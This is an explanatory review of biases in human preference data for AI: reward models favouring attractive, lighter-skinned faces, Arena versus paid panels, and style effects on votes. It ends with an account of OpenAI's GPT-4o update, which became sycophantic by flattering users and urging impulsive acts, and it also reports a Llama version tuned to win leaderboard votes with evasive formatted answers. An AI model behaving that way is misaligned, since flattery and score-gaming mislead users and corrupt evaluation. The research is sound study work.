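Faces make it easier to compare a reward model's scores directly with people's judgments. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The 47 participants whose answers they kept each ranked 20 groups of four faces. Some were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

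The researchers told participants that a computer had generated every face, but two of the four in each group were real photographs of celebrities. Two real photographs should be about equally realistic, so someone judging only image quality would have no reason to rank the better-looking person higher. Participants tended to do so whether they were told to judge quality (p ≈ 0.002) or aesthetics (p ≈ 0.0006), and the effect was larger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). They also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. They did not tend to rank familiar faces higher.

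Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so placing a face first may have made it seem more attractive. Ratings from a separate group would have avoided this problem.

Mannering and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated tournaments with the participants' rankings to see how such choices could affect a leaderboard. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and work like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. When they matched the less attractive real face from each group of four against the more attractive generated one, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three. When they matched the more attractive real face against the less attractive generated one, the real faces led by only 12 points.

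The average difference in attractiveness was 34 points in the first tournament and 10 in the second, so the two results aren't symmetrical. Both matchups were also artificial, and Mannering and colleagues present them as signs of a weakness in leaderboards, not as an estimate of its effect. Many pictures on a real leaderboard have no faces. Asking people to rank by quality instead of aesthetic preference helped only a little, reducing the generated faces' lead in the first tournament from 131 points to 117.

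These participants were paid recruits, so a preference for attractive faces can get into the data even when none of the raters are volunteers. But Prolific's members choose to sign up and are not a random sample of the public.

### The same preference in reward models

Mannering and colleagues then tested whether reward models had learned the preference. They took 100 face pictures and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time, such as blond hair, a double chin or "attractive". Using four random strengths per feature produced 16,000 pictures. They had the reward models score each picture against the caption "a photo of a face", then calculated the correlation between the strength of the edit and the score. A correlation of 1 means that the score rose exactly linearly with the strength of the edit, and 0 means no linear relationship.

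The models they tested included PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on the Pick-a-Pic users' choices, and HPSv2.1, an update of the reward model trained on the 57 contractors' ratings. Another model, MPS, is based on annotators' choices. For HPSv3, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the judgements of recruited annotators with choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord.

| Reward model | Source of ratings | Feature with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
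|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Mainly contractors | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | App users | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Annotators and Midjourney users | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Annotators | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Annotation company | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | Photographers and AI enthusiasts | Blond hair (0.37) | Outside the top five, so at most 0.31 |
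| CLIP | None | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Outside the top five, so at most 0.27 |

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, served as a control because it had not learned from human preferences. Mannering and colleagues wrongly treat the LAION predictor as a second such control, although it learned from people's ratings. The CLIP result still supports their view that the attractiveness effect comes from training on preferences. The LAION predictor shows that a model can learn from volunteers' scores without developing a strong attractiveness effect. But it differs from PickScore in many ways. It learned from averaged scores, mostly of photographs, and it does not use the prompt.

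An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change other things, such as its apparent age or the sharpness of the picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs too, using two collections with attractiveness labels. Its scores correlated with the labels at 0.35 in both. This is weaker than the result for edited faces, but flaws in the editing can't explain it. In a regression that removed the less useful features first, "attractive" stayed in far longer than any of the other 39 features.

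More detailed captions reduced the effect in most models and removed it in ImageReward. The effect may arise partly because the caption "a photo of a face" gives a reward model little else to base a score on.

Reward models can favour an attractive face over a technically better picture. For one pair of pictures, Mannering and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, for an attractive face and GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's far better generator from 2026, for an unattractive version of the same face. The older model's picture had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, yet all four reward models they tried scored it higher. PickScore gave it 20.52 and the newer model's picture 20.03. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that a rater would choose the older model's picture about 62% of the time.

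### What happens to generated faces

Training generators to raise these scores changes the faces they produce. Mannering and colleagues tuned one generator with HPSv2.1 and another with PickScore, and made 5,000 faces after each of three rounds of training. To measure attractiveness, they trained a separate model on people's ratings of real photographs, and it matched 81% of the labels in a test set. By this measure, faces from both generators tended to become more attractive as training went on. They also became younger and more often female.

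The researchers also used ReNO, a method that raises the reward by repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which a generator starts each picture, without changing the generator itself. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", faces from the generator PixArt-α had an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 before optimisation. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward model, the average was 0.87. The reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the pictures had moved away from the request. The same conflict can arise when users ask for deliberately unconventional art.

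Optimisation favoured attractive faces more strongly than people's own choices did. In the simulated tournament, the more attractive faces won only two in three comparisons, but nearly all the optimised faces looked attractive.

Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the effect by correcting each score S for the measured attractiveness A of the face:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to keep the new score Ŝ close to the old one and its mutual information with A low, so that knowing Ŝ would give little information about A. For each of five image generators, they fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 9,000 others. Before the correction, correlations between attractiveness and four models' scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, well below those in the editing experiment. After it, none was above 0.11.

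Some of that success comes from the design, which used the same measure of attractiveness to make the correction and to test it. Any bias in the measure passes into the corrected scores. The correction would also be wrong for a user who asked for an attractive face. Still, the result shows that developers can reduce a known bias without recruiting new raters, if they can measure the feature involved.

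The researchers also looked for ways to collect less biased ratings. Asking about quality rather than aesthetic preference helped slightly. People who took longer over the survey seemed less affected by looks, but this could have been chance. ImageReward's annotators had to rate each picture on several qualities before they ranked it. Mannering and colleagues suspect this made them look more carefully, though nobody has tested that explanation separately.

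### Race, gender and exposed skin

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used the same noise-adjusting method to test how reward models change the people in pictures. Their prompts were for full-body photographs of men and women doing ordinary things, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. After 100 steps of optimisation, they used an automatic classifier to detect sexual content. PickScore caused the largest increase, with the share of flagged pictures rising by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Women's clothes also tended to cover less of their bodies.

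For race, they used prompts that gave only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman from that prompt. Then they optimised the picture and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. They judged this by comparing each picture with portraits of real people who had stated their own race.

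Optimising images for HPS or ImageReward, both trained on paid raters' choices, made most people look white. Averaged over the Asian, Black and Latino starting groups, the share who ended up looking white was 89% for HPS and 76% for ImageReward. It was 36% for CLIP, and 21% and 20% for PickScore and the LAION predictor, which were both trained on volunteers' ratings. Optimisation can alter a face even when the reward has nothing to do with people, so Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested a reward based only on the amount of fine detail in a picture, which gave 20%. In this test, the two models trained on volunteers' ratings had hardly more effect than that neutral reward.

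The raters may not be responsible for all of this difference. The researchers multiplied each score by a different number before optimising, 5 for HPS and 0.05 for PickScore, because the scores have different scales, so some reward models may have had a stronger effect on the pictures than others.

Scoring fixed pictures avoids the problem of unequal pressure. Abdel Magid and colleagues took sets of near-identical pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender and scored them with the same prompts. HPS and ImageReward gave white people the highest average scores and Asian people the lowest, even with unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". PickScore and CLIP showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Some of the pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

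Reward models also tended to score images of men higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and images of women higher for jobs that mostly women hold. Raters' preference for the familiar could produce this pattern, but so could the web images and captions used to train CLIP, since PickScore and HPS both started from versions of it.

The direction of gender changes can depend on the prompt. In Mannering and colleagues' tests with simple requests for a face, optimising with HPSv2.1 turned 61 men into women and only 3 women into men. In the occupation test, HPS turned 16% of women into men and 13% of men into women, so these reward models do not always favour women.

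### Testing the link to self-selection

Volunteering can't be the only reason that reward models favour attractive faces. If it were the main reason, PickScore, which was trained on volunteers' choices, should show the effect much more strongly than models trained on paid annotators' choices. PickScore's correlation is 0.64, while those models range from 0.30 to 0.68, with HPSv2.1 the highest. The paid participants in the ranking study also preferred attractive faces.

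HPSv2.1 may not have been trained on paid ratings. On their code page, *HPS v2* (tgxs002, 2023), its developers say only that they used "higher quality datasets" than for the previous version, and don't say who rated them. MPS, at 0.49, supports the same conclusion without this uncertainty, since Ma and colleagues list its ratings as coming from annotators. HPSv3 isn't evidence either way because its data came from both kinds of rater.

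Volunteering could still make the effect stronger. Comparing the available models can't show whether it does, because their raters also had different instructions. Pick-a-Pic asked users to click on the image they personally preferred. ImageReward's annotators followed a written guide, and ImageReward had the weakest attractiveness effect of the five models compared, which might be due to the annotators, the instructions, or both.

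The same difficulty affects the results on race and sexual content. At face value, they would suggest that paid raters' preferences lead models to make people look whiter, while volunteers' preferences lead them to show people with fewer clothes. The explanation for the sexual content is plausible, since Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who generated images unsuitable for work and filtered the prompts, but acknowledged that some of this material remained. PickScore may therefore have learned from people who wanted sexual pictures and chose accordingly. In that case, self-selection would have affected which subjects users requested, and these users might judge a non-sexual picture, such as one of someone eating a pizza, much as anyone else would.

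A reward model trained on one group's choices can also be tested on another's. PickScore was trained on the choices of app users. On a set of newer pictures that the HPS developers had people rank, it predicted the preferred one 67.8% of the time, according to tgxs002, while a single human judge managed 65.4%. App users and annotators evidently share many preferences. But this doesn't prove that the two groups have the same taste, because a reward model learns from thousands of people, and an average often predicts a majority better than an individual does.

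Models trained on other people's ratings were less successful at predicting the app users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues found that ImageReward, trained on paid raters' judgements, scored 61.1% on this task, where random guessing scores 56.8%. The first version of HPS, trained on Discord users' choices, scored 66.7%. HPS may have done better because the two groups of enthusiasts resemble each other more than either resembles paid raters. The difference could also be due to the instructions raters received, or to both groups of enthusiasts judging pictures they had asked for. The LAION predictor was also trained on volunteers' ratings, but it scored 56.8%, no better than guessing.

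To isolate the effect of self-selection, researchers would need to show the same pictures to people who had come to an app on their own and to people recruited to match the target population. Both groups would need the same prompts, instructions, screen layout and pay, and each person would rate the same number of pictures. If the volunteers still disagreed with the recruits more often than with one another, self-selection would be the likely reason.

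Each group could supply half the prompts, with everyone rating pictures from both halves. This would separate the volunteers' taste from their choice of subjects. The researchers could then train one reward model on each group's ratings, with the same starting point and settings, and audit both. A much cheaper first step would be to show users of an image app the 400 faces from the attractiveness study, which paid participants have already ranked.

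## How public voters compare with recruited samples

Researchers have large collections of judgements of chatbots from both volunteers and paid recruits. The volunteers vote on Arena, a public site that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. The recruits took part in two studies, HUMAINE and PRISM, which also recorded who they were. The volunteers and recruits judged different answers to different questions, which limits how directly their judgements can be compared.

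### Who votes on Arena

An Arena visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only afterward, so a famous name can't influence the vote. According to Arena's 2026 post *$100M in eight months*, the site has more than 10 million visitors a month and has collected over 82 million votes from 700 million conversations.

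Arena users cast about one vote for every nine conversations. Some conversations involve only one model, so there is nothing to compare, but users can also skip voting in the blind contests. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's data depend on people's decisions to use the site and to vote.

Arena collects no demographic data. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies a public log of about 1.8 million votes cast up to August 2024. For each vote, the log gives the two models, the result, the time, the language of the prompt, and a coded identifier derived from the voter's network address, but not the voter's age, sex or country.

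The identifiers show how evenly people share the voting. Chen and colleagues report that, for 70% of the log, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, while the rest averaged two or three votes each. This is much more even than in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, where 50 people gave most of the ratings. But identifiers don't correspond exactly to people, since an office may share one address and a single voter may use several.

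The site's founders, Chiang and colleagues, did not know who its voters were but expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. They warned that this could bias the results. In late 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal noted in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that no study had described the motives or behaviour of the average user of such a site.

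Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, recipes, pet care and database queries, and the largest topic made up only 1% of prompts. English's share has fallen quickly, from 77% of conversations as of January 2024 to 57% of the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, nearly all of them from 2024. Language can affect the results. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split Arena's votes by language and found that one model was strongest on average, but serving every language group well took a mix of four models.

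### The case for open voting

LMArena's founders see self-selection as an advantage. On a page explaining how the site works, the company argued that unpaid voters take part out of interest and include experts "you can't hire through labeling firms". About 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't prepare their models for particular questions. In a January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation*, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos called live evaluation by real users the gold standard.

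Arena has also likened its voting to democracy, in which people need to take part to be represented. Unlike an election, Arena's voting has no register of eligible voters from which analysts could work out who did not vote. It also does not limit each person to one vote, so Arena's keenest visitors can vote repeatedly.

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a random sample of contests between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written each answer. They checked facts with a search engine and usually spent three to five minutes on each contest.

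| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Voters agreed with each expert | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | Its win rate among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Voters and experts preferred the same model overall, but voters gave it fewer wins. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap in agreement to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The test therefore provides some evidence of how careful the voters were. It can't show whether they shared the public's tastes, because the experts were Berkeley graduate students, who aren't typical of the public either.

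A later check by Surge AI, a company that sells human labelling, had a much worse result. Surge reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about what random choice would have produced if every vote had named a winner. Surge competes with free voters, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The answers it reviewed may also have been closer in quality than those in the check by Arena's founders, which compared a strong model with weaker ones. People tend to agree much more when the gap in quality is large, as the annotators of Human Preference Dataset v2 did.

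Even careful people often disagree about open-ended answers. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates, gave them unlimited time, and had them judge essay-like answers on qualities such as reasoning and organisation. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A site therefore can't identify careless voters by their disagreement with others alone.

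Careless votes can change a model's ranking. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of 55,000 real Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five, and one stayed where it was. The 10% was an assumption, because they didn't know what share of real votes is careless.

### What wins a vote

Surge AI claims that Arena's voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. Fradkin and colleagues tested what voters reward using about 128,000 English-language contests from 2024 and 2025. They had an AI model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, style and other features affected the votes. Accuracy mattered most, but style also mattered, and voters differed widely in how much they liked features such as length and tables.

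Arena's voters may be a narrow group, but these differences in taste were large enough to affect which model suited each person. Fradkin and colleagues predicted that choosing among ten models' answers according to the question would win 54% of the time against always using the single best model for the average voter. Choosing according to both the question and the person's tastes would win 65% of the time.

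To reduce the influence of style on its rankings, Arena adds measures of length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Each d is a difference between the two answers, such as how much longer answer A is, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The fit can then attribute some of a model's wins to its style, and Arena ranks the models by their scores after this adjustment.

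Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, extended this method to Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government launched in October 2024. They analysed about 137,000 votes on French answers from 116 models, excluding ties. They measured only the text that voters could see when voting. For each feature, the table shows how much an answer's odds of winning increase when it leads by one standard deviation.

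| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The effects of formatting shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more bold text, headers and lists. The remaining effects are modest, since an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.6%. Variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, had a larger and steadier effect, though technical terms and names might account for some of it.

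Small effects add up when a model formats nearly every answer the same way. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

It is unclear whether adjusting the ranking for formatting improves it. The adjustment removes a bias if voters like bold text for its own sake, but it removes credit for real quality if good models also organise their answers well. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes. The raw ranking matched all seven slightly better than the adjusted one, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the presentation of an answer while keeping its content the same.

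The effect of bold text also depended on the length of the conversation. In the full analysis, it added 15.8% to the odds after a single exchange but 3.1% after two or more. This could mean that voters who read more care less about appearance. However, people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

Compar:IA's voters are volunteers too, so these results can't show that volunteers like formatting more than other people do. PRISM's paid participants also gave higher scores to longer answers and answers with numbered points, although the researchers had told the models to use no more than 50 words. A preference for longer, more structured answers may be fairly common.

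### Fitting models to the voters

Developers use Arena to learn what its voters like. LMArena told its users that AI companies test unreleased models on the site under code names and find out, for example, "which phrasing sounds more helpful". The site also shares some of its data with the companies. LMArena said users' preferences had already changed how developers trained models and which ones they released.

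*The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* argues that this arrangement distorts the rankings. According to The Decoder, its analysis of more than two million comparison records concluded that the system favours large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Arena disputed this in a published reply, saying that it would state explicitly that every company may test several versions of a model before release, and that the resulting selection bias disappears quickly.

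When a company tests ten versions on Arena and releases the highest scorer, that version was probably a bit lucky and probably suits Arena's voters a bit better than the others. New votes soon correct for the luck, as Arena says, but they don't correct for the better fit because they come from the same crowd. If that crowd has unusual tastes, the released model will reflect them.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known example of such fitting. Surge AI says Meta tuned a version of it specifically to do well on the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, that version avoided answering and produced a list of options with bold text and emoji. Few Arena voters would probably call this a good answer, so the training may have pushed a mild preference too far. That could have happened with any group of raters.

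### Changing voters and changing standards

A crowd of volunteers can change over time because new people arrive and those who stay change their minds. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at the share of voters who press "both are bad". They used only contests between models whose versions never changed, such as dated releases and models with published weights. That left 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

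When the same two models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Harder questions didn't seem to be the reason, because the rise was almost as fast after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and it was still 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English. Changes to the website didn't explain it either.

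Individual voters evidently became harder to please, so the rise in the share was not only due to a change in who was voting. When the researchers compared each identifier with itself, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same two models at least a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points. This evidence comes from returning voters. Only 6% of identifiers spanned at least a month, though they cast 29% of the votes.

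Later newcomers were also stricter. Among first recorded votes from each identifier, the share rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere, or the site may have begun to attract more critical people. The data can't separate these explanations.

Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier than their use of "both are bad". When voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. A model's "both are bad" rate from 2023 therefore isn't comparable with one from 2024, but pairwise win rates are safer to compare.

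Frequent voters were also stricter than occasional ones. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers. A panel of people who rarely use chatbots might therefore be more lenient than Arena's regulars even if it ranked the models in the same order.

### HUMAINE's recruited panel

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific for HUMAINE, which they describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants earned £9 an hour and compared 28 chatbots, two at a time. As on Arena, they chose their own topics and didn't know which models they were using. However, they had to exchange at least three messages with the models before judging them, and the typical conversation had six. Each message went to both models, so the participant's side of the two conversations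 was the same.

Participants then picked the better model, or a tie, on five criteria: task performance, communication, conversational flow, trustworthiness and safety, and overall preference. This produced 119,890 judgements from 23,978 comparisons. An AI monitor warned participants who typed single words or repeated themselves, and the researchers removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

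Petrova and colleagues filled quotas for 22 groups, or strata. Six combined a country with an age band (18–34, 35–54, or 55 and over), eight combined a country with an ethnic group, and eight were groups of party supporters or, in the United States, independents. Each of the 22 had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. One person could belong to several groups, so a young Hispanic Democrat, for example, could take part as a member of three.

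This overlap creates a problem. If young people and Democrats both seem to like a model, the cause could be their age, their politics or both. The researchers therefore fitted a single hierarchical model to all the comparisons. It gives each chatbot an overall skill and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group:

advantage of A over B = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

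The formula adds together the adjustments for the rater's own groups. The √3 keeps three sets of adjustments on the same scale as one. The fit pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the data support them, so a few odd votes from one group have little effect. A separate term allows for ties. Petrova and colleagues then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share in census data (a form of post-stratification), to estimate how the wider population would rank the models.

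Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 ranked second, followed by three models too close to separate, including Mistral's Magistral Medium. Differences further down the list were small.

Age divided the participants most. To measure this, the researchers took each model's rank within a group, found how far it was from the model's overall rank, and averaged these distances. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium shows what such shifts can look like:

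| Age group | Magistral Medium's rank in the United States | Its rank in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 1st | 2nd |
| 55 and over | 5th | 10th |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as participants' age increased, and it ranked first among older participants in both countries. Older participants also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of overall comparisons, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, because a slight change in score can move a model past several others with nearly the same score. Chance also shifts ranks in any group, whatever its members prefer. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should have affected age, ethnicity and politics about equally. The gap between 2.8 and 1.3 is therefore better evidence of a real difference than 2.8 alone.

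It is less clear that the age groups had different tastes, because participants chose their own topics and the hierarchical model does not adjust for topic. PRISM found, for instance, that older people were more likely to discuss elections and travel. If younger people ask questions that suit Magistral Medium, it could rank higher among them even if all age groups would judge a given answer the same way.

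The results also depended heavily on the question. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that these qualities rarely come up when people choose their own topics. Magistral Medium ranked second for the smoothness of its conversation and twelfth for trust and safety, so even a perfectly representative sample would rank models differently depending on the question.

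### PRISM and the choice of sample

PRISM is smaller but covers more of the world. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The sample included groups matched to the British and American populations by age, sex and ethnicity, and smaller groups from elsewhere that the researchers balanced by region.

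Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model.

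The rankings depended on who rated the models and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The top places also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so even a representative sample can be too small to give a stable ranking.

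Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena's votes. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. This is one of the few direct comparisons between public voters and recruited raters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who the raters were, because the prompts also differed. Arena's prompts included more coding and practical tasks, while about 60% of PRISM's conversations were about values or controversies.

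The choice of subject could explain much of the difference. Refusals lowered PRISM's scores considerably, and a cautious model is more likely to refuse a question about abortion than one about a spreadsheet. However, refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

Another experiment in PRISM gives clearer evidence about sampling because it used the same conversations and models throughout. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a group of people, used the group's ratings to choose one model, and calculated how satisfied everyone else would be with it. They did this separately for the American and British samples.

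Larger representative groups generally chose models that pleased the population more. In the United States, a group of 100 men made a worse choice for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole population. But a group of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative group did, while leaving non-white people worse off.

When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Better sampling would help a developer find the model that people like most, but more than half of these participants would still have preferred another one.

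### Volunteers against paid panels

A difference between the rankings from Arena and those from the two recruited samples could come from any of several features of the studies.

| | Arena | HUMAINE | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Anyone who visits | Prolific members in two countries | Prolific members in 38 countries |
| Reward | Free use of the models | £9 an hour | £9 an hour |
| Background recorded | None | Age, ethnicity and politics | Detailed survey |
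| Topics | Raters' own | Raters' own | Often values or controversies |
| Messages before judging | At least one | At least three | One |
| Judgement | Better answer, tie or both bad | Better model or tie, on five questions | Score from 1 to 100 |

Arena and HUMAINE both let people talk about anything, but users of the two may have chosen different subjects. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport or cooking, and only 2.4% were requests for technical help. Kirk and colleagues describe Arena's prompts as focused on coding and practical tasks, though only two of the 16 largest topics Chiang and colleagues found were about programming (database queries and web development).

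No published study seems to have had open voters and a recruited sample of the public judge the same answers. Arena has released well over 100,000 contests with their prompts and answers, and a research team could show a few thousand of them to a recruited sample. The original voters judged answers to their own questions, so the team should also show the contests to other Arena visitors.

The two crowds agree on at least one result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first in HUMAINE, was also the best of ten models for the average voter in Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena, and the strongest on average in Khalaf and colleagues' analysis. This is mild evidence that Arena's voters aren't very unusual. But different kinds of people might all recognise a clear leader and still disagree about models closer in quality.

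HUMAINE bears on self-selection mainly through its evidence that preferences vary with age. Nobody knows the ages of Arena's voters, so the size of any resulting bias in its rankings is unknown. The voters could also differ from other people their age in their enthusiasm for AI.

Prolific's members have also selected themselves, by joining the site and choosing which studies to take. Of PRISM's participants, 84% had used a language model before, either directly or inside another product, and 28% said they were very familiar with them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that paid workers may have different motives from the wider population. HUMAINE's census adjustment corrects for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for traits such as education or an interest in trying new technology.

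Three employees of Prolific wrote HUMAINE, and the company sells access to recruited participants, so it gains when open voting looks unreliable. That doesn't make their results wrong, and they have released the data for others to check. An independent team could use it to test whether the age groups still differ when people ask about the same subjects. Testing whether people outside the panel share these preferences would require new participants.

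## What thumbs and reactions taught deployed chatbots

Arena's visitors and HUMAINE's participants set out to compare chatbots, but most people use chatbots for other purposes, and a few of them react to replies with a thumb or a heart. OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on these reactions and described what went wrong. Their accounts cover products with very large numbers of users, though each company chose what to disclose.

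### From a button press to a reward

A thumbs-up applies to only one answer, so nobody knows what the user would have thought of a different answer to the same prompt. The usual Bradley–Terry training doesn't fit this data because it uses comparisons between two answers. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict how likely an answer is to get a certain reaction, and use its prediction as the reward.

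*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers labelled an answer 1 if it had received a Love and 0 if it hadn't. Only about 0.1% of answers had one, so they raised the share to 10% in their million training examples.

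To test whether the lack of pairs matters, they took an existing set of comparisons and kept one random answer from each pair, labelled as a winner or a loser. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, which suggests that developers can manage without pairs. But a rater had judged every answer in that experiment, so it doesn't show that developers can treat a missing reaction as dislike.

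A silent user may have disliked the answer, liked it but seen no reason to react, or never discovered the heart. Roughly,

chance of a Love = share of users who like the answer × share of those users who press

Suppose 80% of users like a plain correction and 60% like a warm farewell. If one in 1,000 of those who like the correction press Love, and one in 200 of those who like the farewell do, the farewell will get almost four times as many Loves, although fewer people like it.

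If developers use only answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they don't have to label the unrated ones, but they learn only about answers that users reacted to. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users react far more often to failures than to answers that delight them. Users can't record complaints with a "love" reaction.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

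OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it gave no estimate of how much.

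Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. It compared the two on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it relied on for releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

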